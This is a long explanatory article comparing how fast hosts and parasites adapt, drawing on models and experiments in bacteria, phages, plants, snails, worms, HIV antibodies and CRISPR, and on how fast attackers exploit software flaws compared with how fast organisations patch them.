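In both models, the contest is the same kind everywhere. Nuismer (2006), in *Parasite Local Adaptation in a Geographic Mosaic*, lets selection vary from place to place, so that the two species select strongly on each other in some places and hardly at all in others. These differences sometimes matter more than relative migration, and they can lead to "virtually any pattern" of local adaptation or maladaptation. So even if we knew exactly how much each side migrates, we couldn't always predict which would be locally adapted.

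### When shorter generations do harm

In 2002 Gandon and Michalakis published a metapopulation model that also varied population size, mutation rate and the parasite's generation time. More mutants or more migrants helped a species to adapt locally. Shorter generations did not always help the parasite, and made it worse at keeping up with an evolving host when the parasite had too little genetic variation.

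This happens because selection removes variants as well as spreading them. In a hypothetical pond, 1,000 parasites are split evenly between type 1 and type 2. For one year nearly all the hosts suit type 1, and the ratio of type 2 to type 1 halves each generation. With 5 generations a year, the ratio falls to 1 to 32, leaving about 30 type-2 parasites. With 20 generations a year, it falls to about 1 to a million, so in a population of 1,000, type 2 dies out.

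Then the hosts change, and type 2 becomes the useful one. Among the slower parasites, it recovers to half the population in five generations, which takes a year. The faster parasites have no type 2 left and can regain it only by mutation.

If one type-2 parasite arrives from another pond in each generation, the faster population keeps about two type-2 parasites through the bad year. When the hosts change, type 2 recovers in nine generations, which is less than six months at 20 generations a year. Migration therefore turns short generations from a handicap into an advantage. A study that compared generation times without accounting for migration could find an effect in either direction, or none.

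### Comparisons across many species

Greischar and Koskella (2007), in *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation*, used a meta-analysis to combine the results of 54 studies covering 57 pairs of host and parasite. They tested the theoretical prediction that parasites show more local adaptation when they migrate more, reproduce more often or are more virulent (more harmful to their hosts).

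As predicted, studies of parasites that migrate more than their hosts reported local adaptation significantly more often than studies of parasites that migrate relatively little. No effect was found for generation time or virulence, according to the table of results in Poulin and Forbes (2012), *Meta-analysis and research on host–parasite interactions*.

This result shows that a parasite's shorter generation time is not a reliable sign that it will be locally adapted, which is enough to reject the common claim as a rule of thumb. Generation time may still matter. Parasites usually have the shorter generations, so a sample of 57 pairs may contain few in which the host does, and a comparison with few cases on one side can easily miss a real effect. If Gandon and Michalakis are right, short generations may also have helped some of the parasites and hindered others.

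Hoeksema and Forde (2008), in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting local adaptation between interacting species*, came to a similar conclusion about migration, but only from reciprocal experiments, which test the parasites from each place on the hosts from each place. In these experiments, the relative migration of host and parasite predicted local adaptation better than any other trait, and parasites were significantly locally adapted only where they migrated more than their hosts. When Hoeksema and Forde added nonreciprocal experiments, which showed less local adaptation overall, none of the traits explained the results.

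This is more likely because the nonreciprocal experiments blurred the migration effect than because the effect is fragile. Those experiments leave out combinations that are needed to separate local adaptation from general differences between populations. Still, Poulin and Forbes count only 29 independent results in this meta-analysis, which isn't many for comparing several traits. The two teams also published on the same subject within about a year of each other, so they probably used many of the same experiments, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

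Comparisons between species may not show whether migration explains local adaptation, because parasites that migrate a lot may also differ from the rest in other ways that could explain it, such as having larger populations. To test the effect of migration alone, researchers have to change the migration rate of a single pair of species and keep everything else the same.

### Moving bacteria and phages between tubes

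*The effect of migration on local adaptation in a coevolving host-parasite system* (Morgan, Gandon and Buckling, 2005) describes an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and phage phi-2. The two evolved together in separate populations with no migration, migration of phages only, or migration of bacteria only. The phages became locally adapted when only they migrated. They were locally maladapted when neither migrated and when only the bacteria did.

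The phages may have gained more because they had less variation to begin with. Their populations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bacteria's. Their genome is also much shorter, at about 40,000 letters of DNA compared with 5 million, which leaves fewer places where a useful mutation can occur. Morgan and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear, but they expected phages to gain more even if both species migrated at the same rate.

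Their 2007 experiment tested this. They started 18 populations and kept them apart for six transfers so that they could diverge and migrants would bring something new. They then used each population to start six new tubes, one for each migration rate: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The 108 tubes were in groups of three, with six groups at each rate. Before each of the next twelve transfers, the researchers took the given percentage of the culture from each tube in a group, mixed the three portions, and returned an equal amount to each tube. Bacteria and phages therefore always migrated together.

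The shortest generation time of both species is about 40 minutes, so neither side had the advantage that the common claim relies on.

At the fourth, eighth and twelfth transfers, Morgan and colleagues tested how many bacteria could resist the phages from their own tube. Resistance was higher in the tubes without migration than in those with it, so migration had favoured the phages. In the paper's abstract, they write that migration increased this resistance, but in the results section they report a decrease. Among the tubes with migration, they found no significant trend in resistance as migration increased from 0.01 to 50 per cent.

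They also tested bacteria and phages from each migration rate against those from all the others, which shows how broad their resistance and infectivity had become. The two sides responded differently:

| Migration per transfer | Breadth of bacterial resistance | Breadth of phage infectivity |
|---|---|---|
| From none to about 1% | rises | rises |
| From about 1% to 50% | falls | stays level |

Morgan and colleagues suggest that high migration limited the bacteria's adaptation because it let whichever bacterium was fittest at the time spread through every tube. A bacterium with broader resistance than it currently needs grows more slowly, so one with just enough resistance outcompetes it. In an isolated tube, the broadly resistant type might survive until the phages improve and its extra resistance becomes useful. With 50 per cent migration, the faster-growing type soon arrives from another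 tube and displaces it.

Phages may have escaped this because they had fewer useful mutations competing at any one time. Or broad infectivity may lower phages' fitness less than broad resistance lowers that of bacteria. But phages that have evolved alongside bacteria tend to clear smaller spots in a layer of bacteria than their ancestors did, which suggests that broad infectivity also lowers fitness.

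In *P. fluorescens*, the host was ahead when generation times were about equal, and the parasite gained most from migration because it had less variation. We can't conclude that migration generally favours parasites, because the same reasoning predicts that a host with less variation than its parasite would gain more. Morgan and colleagues leave this open. They also note that they studied only the early stages of the contest, when resistance and infectivity are still rising.

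*The impact of parasite dispersal on antagonistic host-parasite coevolution* (2008) describes a further experiment with this pair, focused on phage migration. The two sides evolved fastest, and acquired the broadest infectivity and resistance, when phages moved at an intermediate rate. At high rates the phages in different places became too alike, which slowed both sides. Some migration helped phages in both experiments, but a lot of it did harm only in the 2008 one. In 2007 the phages did no worse at 50 per cent than at 1 per cent.

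Morgan and Buckling also tested the effect of generation time directly in the same laboratory pair, and gave the result in the title of their 2006 paper, *Relative number of generations of hosts and parasites does not influence parasite local adaptation*. This fits with what Greischar and Koskella found across species. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Morgan and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that neither bacteria nor phages become locally adapted early in this contest, even under favourable conditions. If local adaptation doesn't appear, an experimenter can't see whether extra generations would have increased it.

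### Recent tests in the field

Bacteria and phages in a test tube have little to adapt to except each other, but a host outdoors may face much greater dangers than a given parasite. In *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen*, VanWallendael, Wijewardana and colleagues (2025) studied switchgrass, a North American grass, and the rust fungus that infects its leaves. They planted hundreds of genetically different plants in ten gardens from South Dakota and Michigan to southern Texas, and let the local rust infect them. Technicians scored the share of leaf area covered in rust four times over eight weeks.

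In this design, researchers move the hosts and leave the parasite in place. This is more practical because this rust doesn't grow in culture, and moving a parasite to a new region raises more legal and ethical problems than moving a plant. The northern and southern rusts differed genetically, and each was adapted to the switchgrass of its own region. The researchers had instead expected northern plants to suffer most everywhere, because earlier work had found them more susceptible to fungi.

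The switchgrass was locally adapted too, though to the conditions of each region. Southern plants are more likely to die in a northern winter. VanWallendael and colleagues conclude that both sides can be locally adapted at once, especially when the parasite matters less to the host's survival than the rest of the environment. If rust does a plant little harm and a hard winter kills it, selection will favour plants that survive the winter, even if they have no resistance to rust. A host with plenty of variation can therefore still be slow to adapt to a parasite, because the parasite has little effect on its survival.

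Paper wasps in the Alps are harder to explain with the migration models. Seppä and colleagues studied *Polistes biglumis* and a related wasp that takes over its nests and has the host workers raise its young. Earlier research had found local adaptations in both. For instance, hosts invest less in brood and more in protection in populations with the parasite than in those without it, and the parasites take over nests using behaviour and chemical signals that vary from place to place.

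The researchers expected the high mountains between valleys to keep the populations apart. They compared the genes of 215 hosts from 20 populations with those of 33 parasites from five populations. Hosts from nearby populations were genetically similar, and the two species showed about the same amount of migration overall. They concluded that local adaptation doesn't require isolated populations.

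With equal migration, the 1996 model wouldn't predict locally adapted parasites. But nobody in this study exposed hosts to parasites from different valleys, so the wasps' "local adaptations" are not the quantity the model describes. Some host populations also have no parasites, so selection differs sharply from place to place. Under those conditions, Nuismer's 2006 model allows almost any pattern. And 33 parasites are a small sample for estimating migration across the Alps.

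Sometimes neither side appears to adapt to the other locally. Gibson, Mundim and colleagues (2024), in *Do biological control agents adapt to local pest genotypes?*, tested *Pasteuria penetrans*, a bacterium that infects root-knot nematodes, tiny worms that damage the roots of peanuts and many other crops. Farmers would like to use the bacterium instead of toxic chemicals, but its results in field trials have been uneven. If it were adapted to local nematodes, bacteria from a farmer's own field might work best.

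In 2019 and 2020 the team collected both species from six plots in one peanut field in Georgia, and in 2021 and 2022 from six different fields each year. They mixed nematodes with bacterial spores and counted how many nematodes had spores attached, since spores must attach before they can infect. In three of the four years, the bacteria did about equally well on nematodes from the same place and from elsewhere. In the other year, when sampling was within the single field, the chance of infection was 28 per cent higher for nematodes from the bacteria's own plot.

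If the hosts evolved resistance to their local bacteria during the season, this might have hidden local adaptation. To check, the team also paired mid-season nematodes with bacteria from the beginning, middle and end of the season in the first two years. Accounting for this possibility did not produce consistent evidence of local adaptation.

A shortage of mutants is unlikely to explain the lack of local adaptation. A single infected nematode fills with more than two million spores, so a mutation that occurs once in a million spores would turn up about twice in every infected worm. Migration is a more plausible explanation, at least within the single field. Young nematodes travel only centimetres through the soil on their own, but tilling mixes the soil every spring and carries both species from plot to plot. Such mixing is less likely between fields that farmers till separately, yet the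 team found no local adaptation there either. Water, wind and machinery may also carry nematodes. Gibson and colleagues call for genetic data to show how connected the populations are. Without those data, it is impossible to tell whether too much migration or something else prevents local adaptation.

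## How slowly reproducing hosts keep up

A virus that takes two days to infect a cell and release new viruses goes through about 5,000 generations in 27 years, roughly one human generation. If people could adapt only by having children, they would have little chance against such a virus. Yet long-lived hosts are common and survive most of their infections, partly because sex recombines defences they already have and partly because their immune systems adapt within a lifetime. Biologists have also suggested that hosts adapt faster because they have more to lose, but this explains less of their survival.

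### Sex as a source of rare types

Rare combinations of genes help sexual hosts escape parasites, but sex can be a less efficient way to pass on genes. If males don't help with the young, a female who reproduces without mating can pass on her genes up to twice as efficiently as one who mates. If parasites are the reason sex persists, the benefit of rare combinations has to make up for that whole difference.

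*Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites (A Review)* (Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese, 1990) simulated 200 hosts, some sexual and some asexual, and between 2 and 12 species of parasite. The average host parent was 27 years old and the average parasite parent 1.1, so parasites had about 25 generations per host generation. Each host had a string of genes, each in version 0 or 1, and each parasite species attacked one stretch of the string. A parasite with the string 01111 matched a host with 00110 at three places out of five, and parasites with more matches had more offspring. Every year each host caught one parasite of every species, and the 14 hosts whose parasites matched them best died.

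Asexual hosts took over extremely quickly without these deaths. When the deaths were included, sex usually either took over or disappeared within a 400-year run, and it did better when defence involved more genes. When each parasite species attacked two genes and host mutations were rare, nearly all hosts were sexual by the end, as long as the genes recombined at all.

Suppose parasites have wiped out hosts of the three-gene type 000 and then adapted to other types, so that 000 hosts would now do well. An asexual host of type 001 has a 000 offspring only if the third gene mutates, which happens once in 10,000 births at the model's lower mutation rate. But if a 001 host mates with a 010 host and the genes recombine freely, a quarter of their offspring are 000. Sex therefore brings the lost type back 2,500 times as often. When Hamilton and colleagues raised the hosts' mutation rate to 1 in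 100, asexual hosts could recover lost types more easily, and sex did worse.

In earlier versions of the model, the parasites could also be sexual, but those with short generations usually lost sex almost immediately. The model favors sex in one respect, because exactly 14 hosts die each year, however closely the parasites match the rest. Many gene versions that are useless today therefore survive until they become useful again. Hamilton and colleagues found that sex did less well when deaths followed a stricter rule.

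Chile released a rust fungus to control two species of foreign bramble, one asexual and one sexual. The rust severely limited the spread of the asexual bramble but had very little effect on the sexual one. Two species can differ in many other ways, though, so researchers have looked for hosts that reproduce both sexually and asexually.

### Common and rare snails

The New Zealand snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum* includes both sexual snails and clones, which are lines of genetically identical asexual females. Its most common parasite, a worm called *Microphallus*, sterilises the snails it infects. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively followed the clones in one population for five years. When a clone became more common from one year to the next, its share of the infected snails rose over the following year, but not significantly over the same year. In the laboratory, *Microphallus*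 was also significantly better at infecting the four clones that had been common than 40 that had been rare.

*Parasite adaptation to locally common host genotypes* (2000) reports that common snail clones were vulnerable mainly to the parasites that had adapted to them, rather than being easier for any parasite to infect. Local worms infected the common clones significantly more often than the rare ones, but foreign worms did not, and neither did a mixture that included hybrids between worm populations.

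In one population of sexual and clonal snails, initially rare clones almost completely replaced the most common ones within 7 to 10 years, while the sexual snails persisted.

Common genotypes can be infected much more often than rare ones. In a Kenyan population of a snail that carries the human parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*, *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* reports infection in 52.4 per cent of snails whose genotype was found more than once, and in 19.3 per cent of those whose genotype was found only once. But some genotypes may live longer than others, which would give them more time both to become common and to be infected.

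Lively (2017), in *Habitat Heterogeneity, Host Population Structure, and Parasite Local Adaptation*, gives a formula for how much diversity helps. If each parasite type can infect only one host type, then

average chance of infection = 1/H + P × cov(p, h).

H and P are the numbers of host and parasite types, and cov(p, h) is positive when the most common parasites match the most common hosts. If 90 per cent of hosts are of one type and 10 per cent of another, and the parasites matching each type occur in the same proportions, 82 per cent of encounters lead to infection. With nine equally common host types, only 11 per cent do, regardless of how common each parasite type is.

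The hosts in Lively's main simulations were clones, so diversity can protect hosts without sex. A related objection to the theory that parasites maintain sex, made in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, is that parasites select against common types rather than for sex itself. A clone that parasites have made rare is relatively safe again, and it still reproduces more efficiently than its sexual competitors. The theory therefore works best where there are too few clones to match the variety that sex produces.

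### Worms with and without sex

In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers can change how the host reproduces without changing the species. Its hermaphrodites can fertilise themselves or mate with males (outcrossing). *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex* (Morran, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) compared worms that could only self-fertilise, worms that could only outcross, and wild-type worms that could do both. The researchers kept five populations of each kind for up to 30 generations under each of three conditions: without a parasite, with an unchanging strain of the deadly bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, and with *Serratia* that could evolve alongside the worms. In the last condition, they grew each new batch of bacteria from those found in worms that had died within 24 hours.

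All five self-fertilising populations exposed to the evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, after their death rate more than tripled in the first ten. No other population died out under any condition. The evolving bacteria also became more infective to the other worms, but those worms adapted. By the end, the death rate of wild-type worms was about the same as at the start, and that of worms that could only outcross was lower.

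The wild-type worms also changed how they reproduced. Within eight generations, outcrossing rose from 20 per cent to over 70 per cent, whether or not the bacterium was evolving. It then stayed high where the bacterium kept evolving, but gradually fell where the bacterium stayed the same. Outcrossing evidently helped the worms adapt to a new danger, but its benefits outweighed its drawbacks only while the danger kept changing.

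Recombination also requires genetic variation. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that exposure to the bacterial parasite *Serratia* increased outcrossing in genetically variable populations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* but not in inbred ones.

The *Serratia* strain in the 2011 experiment kills about 90 per cent of worms, but most parasites are milder. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, therefore tested four strains of varying deadliness. They added about 50 worms that could self-fertilise to 950 that could only outcross, and followed the populations for 24 generations. Self-fertilisation spread when the worms evolved alongside the less deadly strains, and stayed rare only with the highly deadly ones.

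Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, notes that parasites often select against sex in influential models, which assume that hosts meet parasites at random. If young hosts are even slightly more likely to catch their mother's parasites, those that differ genetically from their mother have an advantage, and parasites favour sex much more strongly.

Outside the laboratory, the benefit of sex can appear within a year. Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, collected wild waterfleas, obtained sexual and asexual offspring from them, and exposed both to parasites from the same population. The sexual offspring were twice as resistant as the asexual ones to parasites from a year later, which had evolved alongside the parents. Resistance matters only to animals that meet the parasite, so a twofold gain in resistance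 is not a twofold gain in offspring.

### Antibodies that evolve in days

Sex still works at the pace of the host's generations. Vertebrates also have a much faster process, in which their immune cells mutate and undergo selection.

Each B cell, a type of white blood cell, carries its own version of an antibody, a protein that can attach to a parasite. When an infection begins, the few B cells whose antibodies fit the parasite start to divide. They copy their antibody genes with about one error per thousand letters, roughly a million times the usual mutation rate. These genes are several hundred letters long, so a cell acquires about one mutation in them every one or two divisions. The cells then compete for pieces of the parasite and for signals from other immune cells. Those that bind best survive and divide again, often more than once a day, and most of the rest die. Within a few weeks,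 far less than one human generation, the body can have antibodies that bind much more tightly than the first ones.

HIV is a hard test of this process because it mutates quickly and can persist for years. Researchers can run a time-shift experiment on a single patient by testing stored plasma, the part of the blood that contains antibodies, against viruses from different dates. *Characteristics of Envelope Genes in a Chinese Chronically HIV-1 Infected Patient* gives the highest dilution at which plasma still blocked half of the infection, so higher numbers mean stronger antibodies:

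| Viruses from | Plasma from July 2005 | October 2005 | April 2006 | March 2008 | December 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 (average) | under 20 | 135 | 384 | 396 | 997 |
| April 2006 (four variants) | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 | 89–328 | 603–1,541 |

The antibodies worked against the patient's earlier viruses but not against those of the same date. They caught up with the July 2005 viruses within three months. They caught up with the April 2006 viruses at some point in the next 23 months, but there are no samples from that period to show when. The patient's own virus stayed ahead even though the patient's plasma blocked over 95 per cent of a test panel of 25 other viruses.

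Other patients show a similar lag, though its length varies. By six months, half of the 18 people in *Evolution of Antibody Responses in HIV-1 CRF01_AE Acute Infection* could block the virus that had first infected them. *Viral Escape from Neutralizing Antibodies in Early Subtype A HIV-1 Infection* describes a Rwandan patient whose antibodies repeatedly neutralised the virus, which then escaped, during the first year.

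However, the virus doesn't always stay ahead. In two patients described in *Superinfection by Discordant Subtypes of HIV-1*, the last plasma sample blocked both early and later variants, but only at fairly low dilutions.

In most people with untreated HIV, antibodies lag some months behind the virus and fail to control it, but they still adapt quickly for a host that takes 27 years to reproduce. Many other viruses change too little during an infection to escape the first effective antibodies, which help to end it.

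### CRISPR and a phage that could not keep up

Bacteria can adapt within a lifetime too. About half of them have CRISPR, an immune system that copies a piece of a phage's DNA, typically about 30 letters long, into the bacterium's genome. The cell then uses this piece, called a spacer, to recognise and cut the DNA of any phage with the same sequence. The bacterium's offspring inherit the spacer, whereas a person's children don't inherit the mutations in that person's B cells.

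A phage can escape if it mutates in the piece of DNA that the spacer matches, or right beside it. Common, Morley and colleagues (2019), in *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, let the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* and a phage evolve together in 48 cultures. They took samples on days 1, 4 and 9 from eight cultures in which both had survived that long, and tested every combination of dates. The table gives the share of bacteria that the phages infected:

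| | Day-1 bacteria | Day-4 bacteria | Day-9 bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-1 phages | 98% | 17% | 0% |
| Day-4 phages | 90% | 74% | 1% |
| Day-9 phages | 85% | 79% | 36% |

The phages adapted. Day-9 phages infected 36 per cent of day-9 bacteria, while day-1 phages infected none of them. But the bacteria adapted faster, so the share of bacteria that phages from the same date could infect fell from 98 to 36 per cent. (Common and colleagues also estimate that day-9 bacteria resisted 99 per cent of phages from all dates, which is higher than these figures imply.) By day 16 the phages had died out in 44 of the 48 cultures. In 11 cultures that had received the largest dose of phage, the bacteria had died out as well, so those don't count as successes for CRISPR.

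A single new spacer gives a bacterium protection, but a phage needs a mutation for every spacer that targets it. If one phage in a million can escape a given spacer, only one in a trillion can escape two at once. Different bacteria may also carry different spacers, so a phage that escapes one cell's spacers can still be stopped by those of a neighbouring cell.

Phages in nature have more ways to respond. Common and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which phages lasted longer when several kinds were present, and in which some escaped by recombining their genes. So the fast-breeding side can also benefit from diversity.

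### When one side has more to lose

In a 1979 paper, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave another reason why one side might adapt faster, known as the life-dinner principle. A fox that loses a race with a rabbit misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses dies. Slow running harms a rabbit more than a fox, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits.

The argument depends on how often the two sides meet. Suppose cuckoos lay eggs in 20 of the 1,000 warbler nests in a valley, and that a cuckoo chick destroys the warblers' whole brood. A warbler that recognises every cuckoo egg will raise only about 2 per cent more young on average than one that recognises none, because most nests never receive a cuckoo egg. But if warblers throw out half of all cuckoo eggs, a cuckoo whose eggs always go unnoticed will have twice as many young as the average cuckoo. Selection is therefore much stronger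 on the cuckoos, even though a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its whole brood. If cuckoos laid in half of the nests, a warbler that recognised their eggs would also raise twice as many young on average as one that didn't.

Like the cuckoo, many parasites lose more by failing than their hosts do. A parasite that can't infect a host usually dies without offspring, while an infected host may recover, and many hosts never catch the parasite. The life-dinner principle therefore predicts that the parasite will adapt faster. Lively notes that in mathematical models, parasites are more likely to be locally adapted when selection is stronger on them than on their hosts.

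Even strong selection may not be enough for a host to keep up. The self-fertilising worms' survival depended almost entirely on resisting *Serratia*, and they still died out.

### The costs of keeping up

Slowly reproducing hosts keep up by maintaining a variety of defences, or by running a fast cycle of variation and selection inside their bodies. Sex maintains the variety, but it can reduce a parent's reproductive efficiency by up to half, and it breaks up combinations of genes that already work well.

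An immune system that can recognise almost any parasite may also recognise the host. When B cells mutate at random, some come to produce antibodies that bind to the body's own tissues. The body removes or silences most of these cells, but the rest can contribute to autoimmune diseases such as lupus. CRISPR has a similar problem because every spacer also matches its own sequence in the bacterium's genome. Bacteria avoid cutting their own DNA there by checking for a short sequence that sits beside the target in the phage but not beside the spacer. Additional spacers reduce the bacteria's fitness very little, so a fast defence doesn't always do its host much harm.

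Generation time leaves out these faster processes. Using 27 years as the human response time to HIV would overestimate the three-month delay in the Chinese patient about a hundredfold. The relevant time is how long the host's fastest process takes to produce a defence that works.

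## Measuring attack and patch times in software

Software has no generation time, so researchers have to measure each side's speed from dates. Security companies publish many such figures, and readers often combine two of them. Attackers now first exploit a flaw a mean of seven days before its patch exists, and organisations take a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch. Adding these figures doesn't show that defenders are 50 days behind, because one is a mean and the other a median, they are counted from different events, and they cover different sets of flaws.

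### The dates in a vulnerability's life

Most of the figures rely on two public lists. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives publicly known flaws a number and an entry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, or KEV, for flaws that somebody has used in a real attack. With these lists added, the invented file-server flaw has a fuller history:

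| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Two years earlier | A programmer introduces the flaw |
| 1 March | A researcher finds it and reports it to the vendor |
| 31 March | The vendor releases a patch and discloses the flaw |
| 2 April | The CVE entry appears, and the customer's scanner detects the flaw |
| 4 April | More than half of the machines (700 of 1,000) have the patch |
| 5 April | An attacker has a working exploit and makes the first attack |
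| 12 April | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 30 September | The customer's staff patch the last machine |

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, times attackers from the release of the patch. Kutscher (2026) gives its latest figure in *M-Trends 2026*. Two reports from other security companies, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), measure from the CVE entry instead. The main source on defenders' patch times is the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the telephone company Verizon. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (Verizon, 2026) summarizes it, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the patching records that the security company Qualys contributed.

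Applied to the file server, their methods give very different results:

| Source | Counts from | Counts to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Patch | First known attack | 5 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | First evidence of an attack | 3 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE entry | CISA listing | 10 days |
| Verizon | Detection by the customer | Last machine fixed | 181 days |
| Abbasi (Qualys) | CISA listing | Share of machines still open 28 days later | 1% or less |

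None of these counts starts when someone first finds the flaw, because attackers who find one rarely announce it. RAND's 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* provides a historical baseline, drawn from a private collection of zero-day exploits. The exploits took a median of 22 days to write, and the flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

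Mandiant's series is the one that people quote most. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives its first and latest points, Information Security Buzz the one for early 2021, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* the two after that:

| Period | Mean time from patch to first exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
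| To early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The minus sign means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available. Without it, the figure would suggest that defenders have a week to install the patch. The SC Media headline wrongly applies the five-day average to zero-days alone. That average also included n-days, and attackers by definition first exploit a zero-day before its patch is released.

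A mean below zero doesn't tell us that attackers usually get there before the patch. Suppose that they first exploit ten flaws at these times, in days after the patch:

−120, −60, −20, 1, 3, 5, 10, 21, 30, 60.

The mean time from patch to first attack is −7 days, but the median is 4 days, and seven of the ten patches came out before the first attack. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* attributes the real negative figures to a heavy tail of zero-day exploitation.

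In 2023 the mean was misleading in the other direction. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities in that year's study were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Attackers therefore exploited most of them before a patch existed, yet the mean exploitation time was five days after the patch. For the n-days, defenders often had longer than that. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing, cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12 per cent of n-days within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month.

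The 2023 mean also excludes 15 flaws that Mandiant treated as statistical outliers. According to ProjectDiscovery, including them would have made the mean 47 days, up from 32 days in 2021–22 if the earlier figure included its own outliers. A few zero-days that go unnoticed for years can greatly change such a mean. For example, a single flaw that attackers had used for 6.9 years before its patch, the average lifetime in RAND's collection, would lower the mean of 138 flaws by 18 days.

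The dates are often rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that victims and vendors often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between −1 and −7 days. The fall from 63 days is much larger and harder to attribute to imprecise dates.

Rapid7's series covers flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 to 28.5 days. Each mean is more than five times its median because a few flaws took far longer than the rest. These times include CISA's own delay, so they would fall if the agency learned of attacks sooner or processed them faster, even if attackers were no quicker.

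VulnCheck's median for 2025 is 120 days, 24 times Rapid7's. This is mostly because VulnCheck counts every flaw for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared that year, even if the CVE entry was many years old. Its median then fell to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which looks like a large acceleration. The counts behind it give a different impression:

| Time from CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
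|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, 38 or 39 per cent of the flaws had been attacked by the end of their first month. The median fell mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old. Within the first month, however, more of the attacks came after publication, when defenders can usually do something.

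### How long defenders take to finish

Verizon reports that the median time for an organisation to fully fix a KEV flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. According to CyberScoop, the figures come from more than 13,000 organisations and measure the time from detection. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the same 32 and 43 days as means, but the real mean is probably much longer, since some machines wait many months for a patch.

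The median repair time of 43 days presumably covers only the 26 per cent of flaws that organisations finished fixing. A median over all the flaws would be longer than the whole period of observation, because organisations never finished fixing about three-quarters of them. If so, an organisation that gave up on its slowest repairs would improve its median.

Qualys's records look better for defenders at first. Abbasi reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, and that only 9 per cent of instances remained open in the long run. An instance is one flaw on one machine, whereas Verizon's full resolution requires a fix on every affected machine, and this probably explains most of the difference. If each machine has a 91 per cent chance of getting the fix, and an organisation has 14 affected machines, the chance that all of them get it is

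0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27.

That is close to Verizon's 26 per cent, although forgotten machines tend to be in the same places, so the chances aren't really independent.

Qualys also measures the share of instances still open at weekly intervals after CISA lists a flaw. At 28 days, the share was 27 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. This is a better measure than the median time for finished repairs because it includes unfixed machines.

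Defenders slowed down even though they seem to have done more work. The number of KEV instances in Qualys's records rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. Based on the shares above, defenders had closed about 216 million of them by day 28 in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59 per cent, but the number still open more than doubled, from 80 million to 184 million. Some of this growth may come from Qualys having more customers or scanning more machines. Verizon also reports an increase, though a smaller one, with the median organisation having 50 per cent more KEV flaws to patch than the year before. A team's backlog can therefore grow even if it patches each flaw as quickly as before.

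According to runZero's *Beyond bugs*, Verizon suggests that these records may show a theoretical limit, a "speed of light" for remediation, since organisations at their best fix only 30 to 40 per cent of instances in the first week after detection. It seems more accurate to call this a limit of current practice, because Abbasi describes a minority of organisations that consistently do better by starting to patch before CISA lists a flaw. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that manual patching can't get faster.

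The fairest comparison would time both sides on the same flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* does this for 52 high-profile flaws with complete timelines, and finds that defenders were slower to fix 88 per cent of them than attackers were to exploit them. These flaws became well known because attackers used them successfully, so the share for all flaws must be lower. The report also repeats Mandiant's average of minus seven days, which adds no new evidence for that figure.

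### What the figures leave out

Most flaws never enter these statistics, because nobody is known to have exploited them. Rapid7 counted confirmed exploitation of 0.8 per cent of severe new flaws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 new CVE entries. Time-to-exploit is therefore an average over a small and unusual minority of flaws. The average can also get longer while defenders become worse off, as would happen if attackers started to exploit thousands of old flaws in addition to the new ones.

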